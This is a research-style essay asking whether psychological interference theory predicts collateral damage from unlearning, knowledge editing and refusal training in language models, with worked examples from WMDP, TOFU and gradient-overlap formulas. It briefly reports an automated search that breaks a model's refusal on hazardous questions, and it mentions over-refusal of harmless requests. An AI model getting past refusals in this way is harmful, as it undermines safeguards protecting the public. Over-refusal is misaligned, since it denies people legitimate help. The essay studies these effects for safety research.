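# Can memory interference theory predict collateral damage from unlearning and targeted safety fine-tuning?

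## What unlearning, editing and refusal training change, and how side effects are measured

Machine unlearning means changing a trained language model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Developers want this because people ask them to delete private data, publishers object to memorized books, and some of what a model learns from the internet could help someone make a biological weapon. Knowledge editing changes one fact at a time, and refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. All three usually work by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The same weights serve many topics, so a change aimed at one topic tends to affect others. Collateral damage is the loss of knowledge or behavior that nobody meant to change.

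In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained Yi-34B, an open model with 34 billion weights, to forget dangerous biology and offensive hacking. As intended, its accuracy on questions about dangerous biology fell from 76.3 to 30.9 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four answers. But the model also got worse at ordinary exam questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Its accuracy fell from 88.2 to 81.9 percent in college biology. In virology, where the questions cover introductory material that any medical student has to learn, it fell from 56.6 to 27.7 percent, barely better than guessing.

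The likely reason virology was lost while most of college biology remained is that virology is more similar to the target. This explanation is too vague to predict side effects because it doesn't specify which kind of similarity matters or how much loss to expect. Psychologists have spent more than a century studying how learning one thing impairs people's memory of another, and their answers are more specific than "similar things suffer". Whether those answers apply to language models is an open question.

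### How the interventions work

An unlearning method uses a forget set, the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and a retain set, the data whose influence should stay. For biology, Li and colleagues used scientific papers on the hazardous topics as the forget set and general Wikipedia text as the retain set. They had also collected ordinary biology papers to retain, but left them out because the method worked better when the two sets were clearly different. So nothing in the update specifically protected virology, which was a neighbor of the forget set. A neighbor is knowledge outside the forget set that resembles it in topic, entity, wording or internal representation.

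The crudest unlearning method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the forget set by adjusting the weights to make the correct next word less probable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the quantity gradient ascent minimizes has no lower bound, so a step can still change the model a lot when the answer's probability is already near zero. After enough steps, general performance drops to zero and the output becomes gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

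Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), also trains the model away from the unwanted answer, but takes smaller steps as that answer becomes less probable. Let q be the probability that the model now gives the unwanted answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss for each forget example is (2/β) · log(1 + q^β), where the developer chooses β. Its gradient gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by a weight, 2q^β / (1 + q^β). At the start, q and the weight are both 1. With β at 1, once the answer is a hundred times less probable than before, the weight is about 0.02 and the example has little further effect on training. As β approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Developers often combine either method with ordinary training on the retain set.

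Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes for every word, without teaching the model new answers. On forget text, RMU pushes the activations at one chosen layer toward an arbitrary target, and on retain text it penalizes any departure from the original model's activations. Li and colleagues called their version CUT and chose the direction using pairs of prompts. They subtracted the activations for a prompt that calls the model an expert at, say, bioterrorism from those for a prompt that calls it a novice. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) describes a version that uses a random direction.

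Training toward "I don't know" attaches a second response to the old cue, the question. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) paired each question in the forget set with one of 100 wordings of "I do not know the answer" and trained on those pairs in the ordinary way, alongside examples from the retain set. Of all these methods, this one looks the most like a classic memory experiment, though Maini and colleagues do not make that comparison.

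Knowledge editing aims to change a single fact. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) represents a fact as a triplet (e, r, o) of entity, relation and object, such as (Lionel Messi, team, Paris Saint-Germain). An edit changes (e, r, o) to (e, r, o′), for example by replacing Paris Saint-Germain with Inter Miami. Some methods change weights in the model's feed-forward layers, which researchers have likened to a key-value store. Others train a second network to produce the weight change.

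Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place. As Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, put it, fine-tuning of this kind teaches a model to avoid certain outputs without removing the capability underneath. Li and colleagues saw the difference when they attacked Yi-34B with an automated search for text that breaks a refusal. The original model refused a hazardous question from each field, and the search got an answer out of it in under 50 steps. After unlearning, the same search still produced gibberish at 2,500 steps. (That is one question per field, so it illustrates the point more than it proves it.)

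Atil and colleagues argue that removing knowledge and changing behavior need different training objectives. When they used an RMU-style objective to reduce toxic language, toxicity fell by only 2 to 3 percent, compared with 6 to 24 percent for an objective designed for that task. They tested toxicity rather than refusal, but the result is a reason to expect that unlearning and refusal training also have different side effects. The typical side effect of refusal training is over-refusal, where the model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The model may still have the knowledge to answer, so refusal counts and knowledge tests measure different losses.

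### Which changes count as damage

Some changes beyond an edit's target are correct. If Messi moves from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, his league also changes, and presumably his country of residence, but his date of birth stays the same. Updating his club without updating his league makes the model inconsistent, while an edit that alters his birth date damages it.

Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits, around this distinction. Four of its six tests check whether the model also updates what follows from an edit: logical implications of the new fact, two kinds of inference that depend on it, and the same fact under another name for the entity. The other two check that facts the edit shouldn't affect stay the same. One edit gives the musician Prince an additional sibling. Afterwards, the model should still name Tyka Nelson as his sister and give the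 same answer about his mother as before. The editing methods they tested were good at changing the chosen fact but often poor at updating its consequences.

Cohen and colleagues use "ripple effect" to mean the further changes that an edit logically requires. Rinberg and colleagues use the same phrase for collateral damage, meaning any unintended change to related knowledge, whether or not a logical relation exists.

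The line is harder to draw for unlearning, because logic doesn't determine how much other virology should be removed along with dangerous virology. Rinberg and colleagues cite an argument that a model can rebuild a removed capability from harmless fragments. If so, a thorough removal has to take some of those fragments too. They decline to specify the ideal pattern of loss. Li and colleagues treat the loss of introductory virology as unlearning too much. That seems right for a model that the public will use, but it is a judgment about what people need from the model, and a developer more worried about weapons could reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

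### What the two main benchmarks contain

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is the benchmark used in the Yi-34B case. Li and colleagues' version has 4,157 four-choice questions: 1,520 on biosecurity, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. To avoid publishing a manual, the writers asked about precursors, neighbors and components of the dangerous knowledge. Later studies use a smaller release with 1,273 biology questions. The questions are used only for testing, while the unlearning uses the separate collections of papers and code.

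TOFU instead uses invented knowledge. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned models on all of them. The task is then to forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors, while the rest form the retain set. Two further sets, one about real authors and one about world facts, are progressively farther from the target. The tests are small, with 40, 200 or 400 forget questions, 400 retain questions, 100 on real authors and 117 on world facts, by the count in *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025).

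Because the authors are invented, the experimenter knows exactly where the model learned every fact about them. But the experiment is artificial, because the model learns these facts during brief fine-tuning, whereas it learns virology from a large and varied body of text.

### Measures and baselines

The simplest measure of damage is the drop in accuracy, which is the share of questions a model gets right before the update minus the share it gets right afterwards. The drop is limited by how far above guessing the model scored before the update. On four-choice virology questions, Yi-34B started about 32 points above guessing and lost 29 of them, or roughly nine tenths. It also lost roughly nine tenths of its margin over guessing on the dangerous biology that Li and colleagues were trying to remove, where accuracy fell 45 points. Relative to these margins, the neighboring subject of virology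 was damaged about as much as the target, even though its raw drop was smaller. College biology lost a tenth of its margin.

Other studies use perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next words. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) divides perplexity after unlearning by perplexity before, so a ratio of 2 means that perplexity doubled.

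Perplexity and accuracy can give very different impressions of the same model. Su and colleagues applied gradient ascent to Llama-3.1-8B and then tested it on Wikipedia passages from subjects far from the forget set. Perplexity rose to 2.31 times its old value, while accuracy on questions about those passages fell only from 59.0 to 56.2 percent. Even on the forget set, perplexity rose fivefold while accuracy fell by only 9.3 points. Perplexity detects disturbances that have not yet caused many wrong answers. The size of a perplexity ratio from one study therefore can't be compared with the size of an accuracy drop from another, though their rankings may be comparable.

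Every measure also needs a baseline. Most studies compare the updated model with the original. The alternative is to compare it with a model trained from scratch on everything except the forget set. This fits the goal of unlearning as Zhang and colleagues define it, which is that the updated model should behave as if it had never seen the data.

The choice of baseline can change how much damage a method appears to cause, because some loss would occur under retraining too. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) show this with image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain. They deleted half of the training pictures of couches and retrained the network, which then recognized 49.6 percent of couches in new pictures, compared with 72.1 percent accuracy over all 100 classes. Part of any weakness on couches may come from having fewer couches to learn from, which is not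 damage from unlearning. After gradient ascent, the original network recognized 31.0 percent of couches in new pictures, so the damage attributable to the method is the 18.6-point gap between the two networks. On the deleted pictures, the network still scored 68.6 percent after gradient ascent, compared with 47.4 percent for the retrained network, so the method had also removed too little of the target while harming the neighbors.

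For large language models, this baseline is mostly impractical. TOFU allows a version of it because its invented authors appear only in the fine-tuning data, so an experimenter can repeat the fine-tuning without some of them. The Yi-34B results have no retrained model for comparison. A model that had never seen papers on dangerous viruses would probably be somewhat weaker at ordinary virology, since those papers also contain plenty of it, but nobody knows how much of the 29-point fall that would explain. A retrained model is the better baseline for judging the method, but the original is still the right one for someone who relied on its virology and wants to know how much worse the update made it.

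### The question from psychology

According to interference theory, memories become hard to retrieve because other, similar memories disrupt them. Retroactive interference occurs when later learning impairs memory for what a person learned earlier, and proactive interference occurs when earlier learning impairs memory for what they learned later. The fan effect is the finding that the more facts a person associates with a concept, the more slowly or less reliably they retrieve any one of them.

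Each of these findings suggests something about which neighbors an update is likely to harm. In this analogy, an unlearning run is later learning, and knowledge of virology is an earlier memory that shares cues with it. The question is whether the human findings predict the pattern of damage in models or only provide names for it afterward.

No published study appears to have derived predictions from interference theory and tested them on unlearning. In the nearest work, *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compares retroactive and proactive interference in 39 language models, and *Learning to Forget* (2026) studies proactive interference in models that read a stream of values, each overwriting the one before. Neither examines what unlearning does to neighboring knowledge. *CoME* (2025) cites a review of retroactive interference, but its aim is to improve knowledge editing by using unlearning.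 Any comparison therefore has to combine memory experiments on people with studies of model updates, most of which were designed to answer other questions.

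## How new learning disrupts old memories in people

In 1900 two German psychologists, Georg Müller and Alfons Pilzecker, published the experiments that gave retroactive interference its name. *Interference theory*, MacLeod's history of the field, describes the experiments. Volunteers studied a list of paired nonsense syllables. One group then studied a second list or, in some of the experiments, looked at three landscape paintings and described them. The other group did nothing before the test. The first group remembered the original syllables less well.

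Müller and Pilzecker thought that a memory needs time to settle after learning, a process they called consolidation, and that demanding activity during this period disrupts it. They found that people forgot more of the first list when the second came 17 seconds later than when it came six minutes later. They also reported that the similarity of the two lists made no difference. If that were true in general, interference theory could not predict which related knowledge an update harms, because any new learning would damage all recent memories alike.

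Consolidation has not held up as a full explanation. *Interference and Forgetting*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the main reasons: new learning still disrupts old memories long after they should have settled, making unrelated activity harder adds little or no forgetting, and similarity between the old and new material matters a good deal. Timing does seem to matter. In *When Learning Disturbs Memory*, people learned German-Japanese word pairs and then a second set, which cut their performance on the first set by up to 20 percent. The disruption was greatest for about 40 percent of them when the second set came within three minutes, and for about a quarter when it came between six and twelve minutes. But most of the work after 1900 studied similarity, which is the part relevant to unlearning and fine-tuning.

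### The paired-associate experiment

The standard experiment has three phases. In the first, people learn a list of pairs labeled A-B, where A is the cue and B is the answer. *Does retrieving a memory insulate it against memory inhibition?* gives MOSS-NORTH as an example. Researchers traditionally teach the pairs by anticipation, in which the learner sees MOSS, tries to produce the answer, and then sees NORTH.

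In the second phase, some people learn A-C pairs such as MOSS-DAMP, which keep the cue and change the answer. Others learn D-C pairs such as WAGON-DAMP, where the cue is new as well. A third group rests. In the last phase, everyone sees MOSS and tries to recall NORTH.

In an invented example, people recall 8 of 10 original answers after rest, 7 after D-C learning and 5 after A-C learning. The total interference from A-C learning is 3 answers. One of those losses comes from learning anything new, since the D-C group had it too, and the other two come from reusing the cue. The same subtraction is worth making for language models, though psychologists have not made that comparison. If an update lowers a model's score by 10 points in virology and 8 points in every other subject, most of the virology loss is unrelated to virology being a neighbor.

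This design is a limited model of collateral damage because the memory that suffers, MOSS-NORTH, is the one the new learning directly contradicts. In knowledge editing, that would be the fact the developer meant to replace, so the basic A-B, A-C result corresponds to a successful edit. Predictions about neighboring facts have to come from experiments where the new cue only resembles the old one, or where people lose memories that the new learning didn't contradict.

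### Why similarity both helps and hurts

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Robinson had 15 people study four-digit numbers for three minutes and then spend three minutes studying more numbers, multiplying numbers, studying consonants or poetry, or reading prose. According to MacLeod, only studying more numbers made recall considerably worse.

In 1931, John McGeoch and William McDonald tested whether people forget more when new material resembles what they have already learned. *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects* (Cox, Kelley and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the design. People learned a list of adjectives until they could recall it perfectly once, then either rested or learned new material that was more or less similar to the list. The more similar the new material, the more of the first list they forgot, and they forgot the most after learning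 close synonyms. The interval was the same length in every condition, so the passage of time could not explain these differences.

Interference doesn't always increase with similarity. The most similar thing a person can study after MOSS-NORTH is MOSS-NORTH again, and that repetition helps them remember it. Charles Osgood called this the fundamental paradox of the subject, and in 1949 he proposed resolving it by treating the similarity of the cues and the similarity of the answers as separate quantities.

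He sorted the published experiments accordingly and found three regularities. When the answer stays the same and the cue varies, new learning helps, and it helps more the closer the cues are. When the cue stays the same and the answer varies, new learning interferes, but less so when the answers are similar. When both change and the answers are unrelated, interference grows with the similarity of the cues. Osgood drew the three as a single surface, with height showing how much the new learning helps or harms. Applied to someone who has just learned MOSS-NORTH, it gives these predictions:

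| Next pair learned | Cue | Answer | Predicted effect on MOSS-NORTH |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSS-NORTH | same | same | most help (ordinary practice) |
| LICHEN-NORTH | similar | same | some help |
| MOSS-NORTHERN | same | nearly the same | some help |
| MOSS-DAMP | same | unrelated | strong interference |
| LICHEN-DAMP | similar | unrelated | weaker interference |
| WAGON-DAMP | unrelated | unrelated | none |
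| MOSS-SOUTH | same | opposite | most interference |

Osgood had some evidence that learning opposite answers in succession produces a special kind of inhibition, but he admitted that the edge of the surface described in the last row was hypothetical.

The surface is roughly a product, s × g(r), where s is the similarity of the cues, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, and g(r) depends only on how the answers are related. The function g is positive when the answers are the same or nearly so, and negative when they are unrelated or opposed. The relation between the answers therefore determines the direction of the effect, which grows with the similarity of the cues and is zero when the cues are unrelated.

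This also explains McGeoch's result with synonyms. His lists had a fixed order, so each word was the answer to the word before it and the cue for the word after it. Replacing every word with a synonym made both the cues and the answers more similar to the old ones, and over the range he tested, the cues had the stronger effect. When Osgood varied only the answers, by teaching people to link the letters "c.m." with *elated* and then with *high*, *left* or *low*, the similar word *high* interfered least.

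Extrapolated from word lists to language models, the surface would imply that a neighbor should be damaged when the questions that call it up resemble those in the forget set and the trained answer is wrong for it. Being on the same topic would not be enough to put it at risk. Where the trained answer is also right for the neighbor, the update should do no harm and might help.

Two weaknesses carry over with it. First, Osgood's data mostly ranked conditions by how much they interfere, without a common scale, and he conceded that nobody could define similarity precisely. Defining it by how far a learned response spreads from one cue to another is circular, because the theory is supposed to predict that spread. In practice, researchers asked judges how similar the items were. Second, lists of word pairs are unlike connected prose. MacLeod reports that a 1955 classroom study with fictional anthropology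 texts found no extra forgetting from reading a second text, while Norman Slamecka concluded in 1960 that the findings from word lists do extend to prose. In his experiments, interference shrank with more study of the original text and grew with more study of the later one.

### Competition or weakening

The surface describes when interference occurs but does not explain why. McGeoch attributed it to response competition. In this account, a person who has learned both lists has two answers for MOSS. NORTH is still in memory at full strength, but DAMP is stronger, so it comes to mind first and gets in the way. Competition should grow with the number of answers attached to a cue, which is close to what John Anderson later measured in his fan experiments.

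Arthur Melton and Jean Irwin concluded in 1940 that competition was not the only cause of forgetting, and they labeled the other cause Factor X. They gave people different amounts of practice on the second list and then had them relearn the first. More practice on the second list caused more forgetting of the first. If competition were the only cause, people who forgot NORTH should often have said DAMP. But beyond a certain amount of practice, people gave fewer wrong answers from the second list, even as they forgot more of the first.

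They proposed that Factor X was unlearning. While people learn MOSS-DAMP, they sometimes think of NORTH, which is now the wrong answer. Each time this happens without reward, the link from MOSS to NORTH weakens, much as an animal stops pressing a lever that no longer delivers food. This unlearning is a by-product of learning something else, unlike machine unlearning, which is deliberate.

The drop in wrong answers doesn't prove this. A person who has practiced the second list thoroughly knows that DAMP belongs to it, and can keep quiet instead of giving DAMP as the answer from the first list. DAMP might still be blocking NORTH even when the person doesn't say it.

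George Briggs showed people the cue and asked for the first answer that came to mind. As people learned the second list, they gave fewer answers from the first, but they might still have remembered those answers and just thought of the newer ones first. Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood improved the test in 1959 by asking for both answers and allowing unlimited time. People could give both DAMP and NORTH, so they didn't have to choose between them. They still recalled fewer first-list answers the more they had practiced the second list, so competition for a single response could not explain the whole loss.

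Recalling one item often impairs recall of the next, so saying DAMP could itself make NORTH harder to recall. People would then tend to miss NORTH on the same cues where they produce DAMP, but MacLeod notes that Edwin Martin later found recall of the two answers to be independent. This makes blocking a less likely explanation. Most researchers of the period accepted that both competition and weakening contribute to forgetting.

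Interference also depends on the type of test. In 1914 Rosa Heine found strong interference when people had to recall syllables and none when they only had to recognize them. Competition between memories would explain this, because a recognition test reduces the competition by supplying the answer. However, a 1947 study did find interference in recognition. Most unlearning studies use four-choice tests, which are more like recognition than recall. If models behaved as Heine's volunteers did, these tests would understate the damage that users notice when they ask open questions.

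### What recovery over time implies

Barnes and Underwood did not think the old answers were gone. They compared the loss to extinction in animals, where the tendency to respond fades but the animal hasn't forgotten the response. An extinguished response often returns after a rest, which psychologists call spontaneous recovery. If the comparison is right, old answers should become easier to recall as time passes after the second list, although people expect memories to fade with time.

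Briggs saw signs of this. His volunteers learned 12 pairs perfectly, then learned new answers to the same cues until they gave the new answers more often than the old. A day later, they gave the old answers more often again. Underwood had found a milder version in 1948 in people who learned two lists. Five hours after learning, they recalled more of the second list than the first. Over the next two days they forgot part of the second list but none of the first, and ended up recalling the two equally well.

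Cox and colleagues repeated the comparison online, with 40 people in each group. Everyone studied two lists of 32 word pairs. Half of the cues in each list also appeared in the other list with a different answer, such as FRUIT-JUICE and then FRUIT-APPLE. On an immediate test, the odds of recalling a first-list answer were half as high for these cues as for cues that had only one answer. A day later there was no significant difference.

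That last result may not show recovery. People recalled less of the first list overall after a day, so the gap could have closed because the undisturbed pairs faded toward the level of the disturbed ones. Alan Baddeley proposed an account of this kind, in which memories of both lists decay quickly at first and then level off. The newer list's early advantage then shrinks without any recovery of the older list. Another explanation is that people's present setting gradually stops resembling the one in which they learned the second list, so that list's answers come to mind less readily. Experiments give this some support. People who learned the two lists in different rooms later recalled the first list better than people who learned both in one room.

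Briggs's result is harder to explain by fading alone, because the old answers overtook the new ones. At least some of what people fail to recall just after new learning is still in memory. *Interference and Forgetting* describes the old answers as suppressed, unlike old data on a computer, which are destroyed when overwritten. People can still recognize suppressed material and relearn it quickly.

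A language model with fixed weights cannot recover lost knowledge over time in this way, because nothing in it changes between tests. The closest equivalent would be an answer that returns under a different prompt or after a little more training. Either would show that the update had made the knowledge harder to reach without removing it, but the mechanism would have to be different from whatever causes recovery in people over a night or two.

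### Practicing one memory can harm another

According to *The Mechanisms Underlying Interference and Inhibition*, most psychologists until the 1980s blamed forgetting on passive or incidental factors, such as delay or learning other material. Many have since come to think that remembering can itself cause forgetting. The evidence comes from a procedure that Michael Anderson, Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork introduced in 1994. Its results resemble collateral damage more closely than those of the A-B, A-C experiment, because people lose memories that nothing has contradicted.

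Participants study category-member pairs, such as FRUIT-orange, FRUIT-banana and FURNITURE-chair. A typical list has eight categories with six members each. Participants then practice recalling half the members of half the categories, prompted by hints such as "FRUIT-or___". About 20 minutes later, they try to recall all the members they studied.

In a 2011 study, Goodmon and Anderson found that people recalled 81 percent of the words they had practiced and 55 percent of the unpracticed words in the same categories, such as *banana*. The baseline was 68 percent, for words in categories that nobody had practiced. Practice therefore raised recall of the practiced words by 13 points and lowered recall of related words by the same amount. Psychologists call this loss retrieval-induced forgetting. Meixensperger and Bäuml describe it as common but not invariable when practice takes place shortly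 after study.

According to the competition account, practice makes *orange* so easy to recall that it blocks *banana* on the final test. According to the inhibition account, the harm happens during practice. The cue FRUIT brings several fruits to mind, so the person has to suppress *banana* to produce *orange*, and *banana* stays suppressed afterwards.

Two variations of the experiment support inhibition. When people restudy *orange* instead of recalling it, they remember *orange* better but don't forget *banana*. If a stronger *orange* blocked *banana*, restudying should cause forgetting too. When the practice hint fits no fruit, such as "FRUIT-wu", people can't strengthen anything, yet they still forget fruits they studied. The question isn't settled, because practice may also disrupt the order people use to remember the list. People forget less when they practice the words in the order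 they studied them.

Older experiments using the anticipation method could not show whether stronger learning or more recall of a second list made people forget the first, because more training on the second list also meant more attempts to recall it. An experiment at the University of Regensburg in 1996 separated the two. Students studied a list of 25 words and then up to four more lists, at either two or five seconds per word. When they took a recall test after each list, longer study of the later lists made them forget more of the first. Without those tests, the later lists still caused forgetting, but learning them better did not increase it. Students who had studied four later lists recalled 13.1 words of the first list after long study and 13.5 after short study, compared with about 19.5 for students with no later lists.

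Developers often protect a subject by training on a retain set that covers only part of it. The human evidence doesn't clearly predict that this will damage the rest of the subject. People who practiced recalling a few fruits got worse at recalling the others, but restudying did no such harm, and training on a retain set resembles restudying at least as much as it resembles recall.

### Linked memories resist interference

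Some people avoid interference by connecting the old answer with the new one. Barnes and Underwood also tested pairs whose second answer was close in meaning to the first. People then recalled the first list better than a control group did, and most of them reported using the first answer as a bridge from the cue to the second. The result fits the part of Osgood's surface where nearly identical answers help. It also suggests a mechanism called integration, in which the cue and both answers form one connected memory, so the answers no longer compete.

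Cox and colleagues found a related pattern with answers that were less alike. When people remembered that an answer had changed and could also give the new one, they recalled the old answer better than they recalled undisturbed pairs, on both the immediate and the next-day test. They recalled the old answer least often when they did not notice a change. These comparisons can't show that integration caused the benefit, because someone who happens to find a pair memorable is likely to do well on every measure for that pair.

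A further experiment by the same researchers comes closer to a causal test. While studying the second list, one group was asked whether each cue had appeared before with another answer and, if so, to type the old answer. A day later, this group recalled old answers to the changed cues better than answers to undisturbed ones. Integration may have contributed, but typing the old answers also gave the group extra practice at recalling them, and Cox and colleagues expected practice to account for most of the gain.

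Goodmon and Anderson likewise treat integration as limiting retrieval-induced forgetting. If they are right, damage need not rise steadily with relatedness. *Banana* is at risk because it shares a category with *orange* and competes with it, but a word that people have firmly linked to *orange* may come to mind along with it and escape forgetting. Both words could be equally close to *orange* on a single measure of semantic distance, so the measure could fail to distinguish them.

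## Why one update to a neural network changes other knowledge

Psychologists who used artificial neural networks as models of human memory needed the networks to forget roughly the way people do. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found that a standard network forgot far more. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes one of their experiments, in which a small network learned 17 addition facts with a 1 in them, such as 7 + 1, until it got them all right. It then practiced 17 facts with a 2 in them. Its accuracy on the first set fell from 100 to 20 percent within five rounds of practice, to 1 percent after ten, and to zero by round 15. Even 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which were in both sets, got worse in the first rounds, although a person would have just been practicing them again.

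Their second experiment replicated Barnes and Underwood's study, in which people learned A-B pairs and then A-C pairs. The network received each cue with a code for the list, so it could in principle keep both answers and give the one from the indicated list. After the same amount of A-C training, people could recall about half of the first list, while the network recalled almost none of it. The network had lost nearly the whole first list before it got any second-list answers right. When the code indicated the first list, the output tended to resemble the second-list answer. Training on both lists at the same time did not cause these problems.

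McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found it with a different task, in which networks studied items one after another and then had to recognize them. The networks quickly forgot items they had learned well. They also didn't get steadily better at telling studied items from new ones with more learning, whereas people do. Unlike Rosa Heine's volunteers, these networks were not protected from interference by being tested on recognition. This is weak evidence against assuming that four-choice tests hide damage in language models.

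### What carries over from people

The amount of forgetting clearly doesn't carry over from people to networks. If the same procedure erases half a list from a person's memory and the whole list from a network, a percentage from a human experiment can't predict how much a model will lose. The order of the effects might still carry over, with the same kinds of related knowledge damaged most in both.

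The networks of 1989 are not a good guide to the amount of interference in language models either, because they started from random weights and knew nothing except the first list. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, a workshop report, describes a remedy Hetherington presented: training the network beforehand on a large body of similar items. French reports that McRae and Hetherington found this eliminated catastrophic interference from later learning in domains with a lot of internal structure. New items then resemble what the network already represents, so it can learn them without disturbing much. Similarly, Davidson (2020), in *Sequential Mastery of Multiple Visual Tasks*, found that in sequences of ten related tasks, the more tasks a network had already learned, the less it forgot when it learned another.

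Language models have had far more prior training than any of these networks, which may be why Yi-34B kept most of its college biology. But the benefit of prior training depends on new material being consistent with old, and unlearning trains a model on targets that contradict what it knows. The cognitive scientist James McClelland notes that rapidly learning inconsistent information can still cause catastrophic interference, and that mixing the new information with known information avoids it. Training on a retain set alongside the forget set is one way to do this.

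Human memory may also have some protection against catastrophic forgetting. In one proposal French discusses, people escape it because the hippocampus stores new memories quickly while the neocortex absorbs them slowly. A language model has no second store of this kind for its weight updates, so a pattern of human forgetting that depends on this protection would not appear in a model.

### Overlapping gradients

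French attributes catastrophic forgetting to the single set of weights that all of a network's knowledge shares. A short calculation turns this into a prediction about particular examples. Let ℓ_f be the model's loss on a forget example f, meaning how badly it predicts the answer. The gradient ∇ℓ_f lists how fast this loss changes with each weight. One step of gradient ascent changes the weights from θ to θ + η∇ℓ_f, where η is a small step size. The loss on any other example q then changes by approximately

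Δℓ_q ≈ η⟨∇ℓ_q, ∇ℓ_f⟩.

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. In a model with three weights, suppose ∇ℓ_f is (2, 1, 0) and ∇ℓ_q is (1, −1, 3). The products are 2, −1 and 0, which add up to 1, so a step of size 0.1 raises the loss on q by about 0.1. The third weight has the largest effect on the loss on q, but it contributes nothing to the sum because the loss on f doesn't depend on it, so the update doesn't change it. If the sum were zero, a small step would leave the loss on q almost unchanged, and if it were negative, the step would lower that loss.

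In a single layer, the overlap between two examples' gradients has two factors. If the layer multiplies its input activations h by a weight matrix, the gradient for those weights is the outer product of h and a vector δ, which describes how the loss changes with the layer's output. The inner product of the gradients for examples q and f is therefore ⟨h_q, h_f⟩ × ⟨δ_q, δ_f⟩. The first factor measures how similarly the layer represents the two cues, and the second measures how similar the output changes needed for the two answers are.

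This is the same form as Osgood's surface, which was roughly the similarity of the cues multiplied by a term that depends on the answers. He was summarizing experiments on people, and none of these studies of networks makes the comparison. The shared form is a reason to expect his ordering of conditions to apply to networks to some extent, though it doesn't establish a shared mechanism. It also suggests that which neighbors are at risk depends on the training method. Training a model to give a new answer should endanger neighbors with similar cues and different answers, as in MOSS-NORTH followed by LICHEN-DAMP. Gradient ascent reverses the sign, so it should endanger neighbors with similar cues and the *same* answer, because it pushes that answer down for both.

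The formula holds only for small steps. French describes "weight cliffs", places where even a small change in the weights radically disrupts earlier learning. A first-order estimate is unreliable near a cliff. Even without cliffs, a fact to which the model assigns very high probability has a gradient close to zero, so the estimated damage is also close to zero, although many steps may still erase the fact.

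### Deleting one example from a linear model

Dolgova and Stich calculate what happens over many steps in linear regression, the simplest model in which examples share weights. The prediction for an example with features x and weights θ is ⟨x, θ⟩, the error r is the prediction minus the true value, and the loss is r². With learning rate η, one ascent step on the deleted example f multiplies f's error by 1 + 2η‖x_f‖² and adds 2η⟨x_q, x_f⟩r_f to the error on a retained example q. Each step is larger than the last because the error on f keeps growing. NPO's shrinking weight is meant to prevent this kind of runaway growth.

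After T steps the error on q is r_q + a·r_f, where r_q and r_f are now the original errors and a is proportional to ⟨x_q, x_f⟩. The new loss is the square of this:

r_q² + 2a·r_q·r_f + a²·r_f².

The middle term corresponds to the first-order rule, and it can help q or harm it depending on the signs of the two errors. With plenty of data, the original model's errors on two different examples are almost uncorrelated, so this term averages out to nearly nothing. The last term can't be negative. It is what remains on average, and it grows with the square of the overlap. Dolgova and Stich's result for the expected loss on q, beyond that of a model retrained without f, is

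excess loss ≈ ⟨x_q, x_f⟩² · c · σ².

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the data, which roughly equals the loss of a well-fitted model on a typical example. The factor c depends on the step size, the number of steps and the deleted example, but not on q. The choice of baseline hardly matters in this case, because removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the fit.

The inner product of two feature vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. The last two columns of the table use a step size of 0.01, chosen for illustration, and give the excess loss in multiples of σ².

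| Cosine between q and f | Cosine squared | Excess loss after 50 steps | Excess loss after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.3 | 31.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 9.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

A close neighbor at 0.9 has 81 times the excess loss of an example at 0.1. Doubling the number of steps leaves this ratio unchanged but multiplies every excess loss by nearly 14. A long run can therefore seriously damage distant knowledge even when the damage from a short run is concentrated near the target.

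The features in this model are fixed, whereas an update to a deep network also changes how the network represents its inputs. The squared rule therefore gives reason to expect steep local damage, but it should not be used to predict how many points a language model will lose in virology.

### Random labels and the limits of repair

Another unlearning method replaces each answer in the forget set with a random one. Dolgova and Stich analyze this for logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability, with at least as many features as training examples. At each step, every forget example gets a new random label, with both labels equally likely, so on average the training moves the model's output toward a probability of 50 percent.

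This pull affects a retained example through its projection onto the forget set, which is the part of its feature vector that a combination of forget examples can reproduce. Comparing the retained example with one forget example at a time can therefore understate the risk. If a retained example q has a feature vector of length 1 and a cosine of 0.6 with each of two perpendicular forget examples, its projection onto the two together has length 0.85, so it overlaps with the pair more than either cosine suggests.

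The damage stays local only in fairly short runs. Dolgova and Stich include weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, and training on random labels does not restore what the decay removes. If training continues to convergence, the model's output drifts to 50 percent for every input, related or not.

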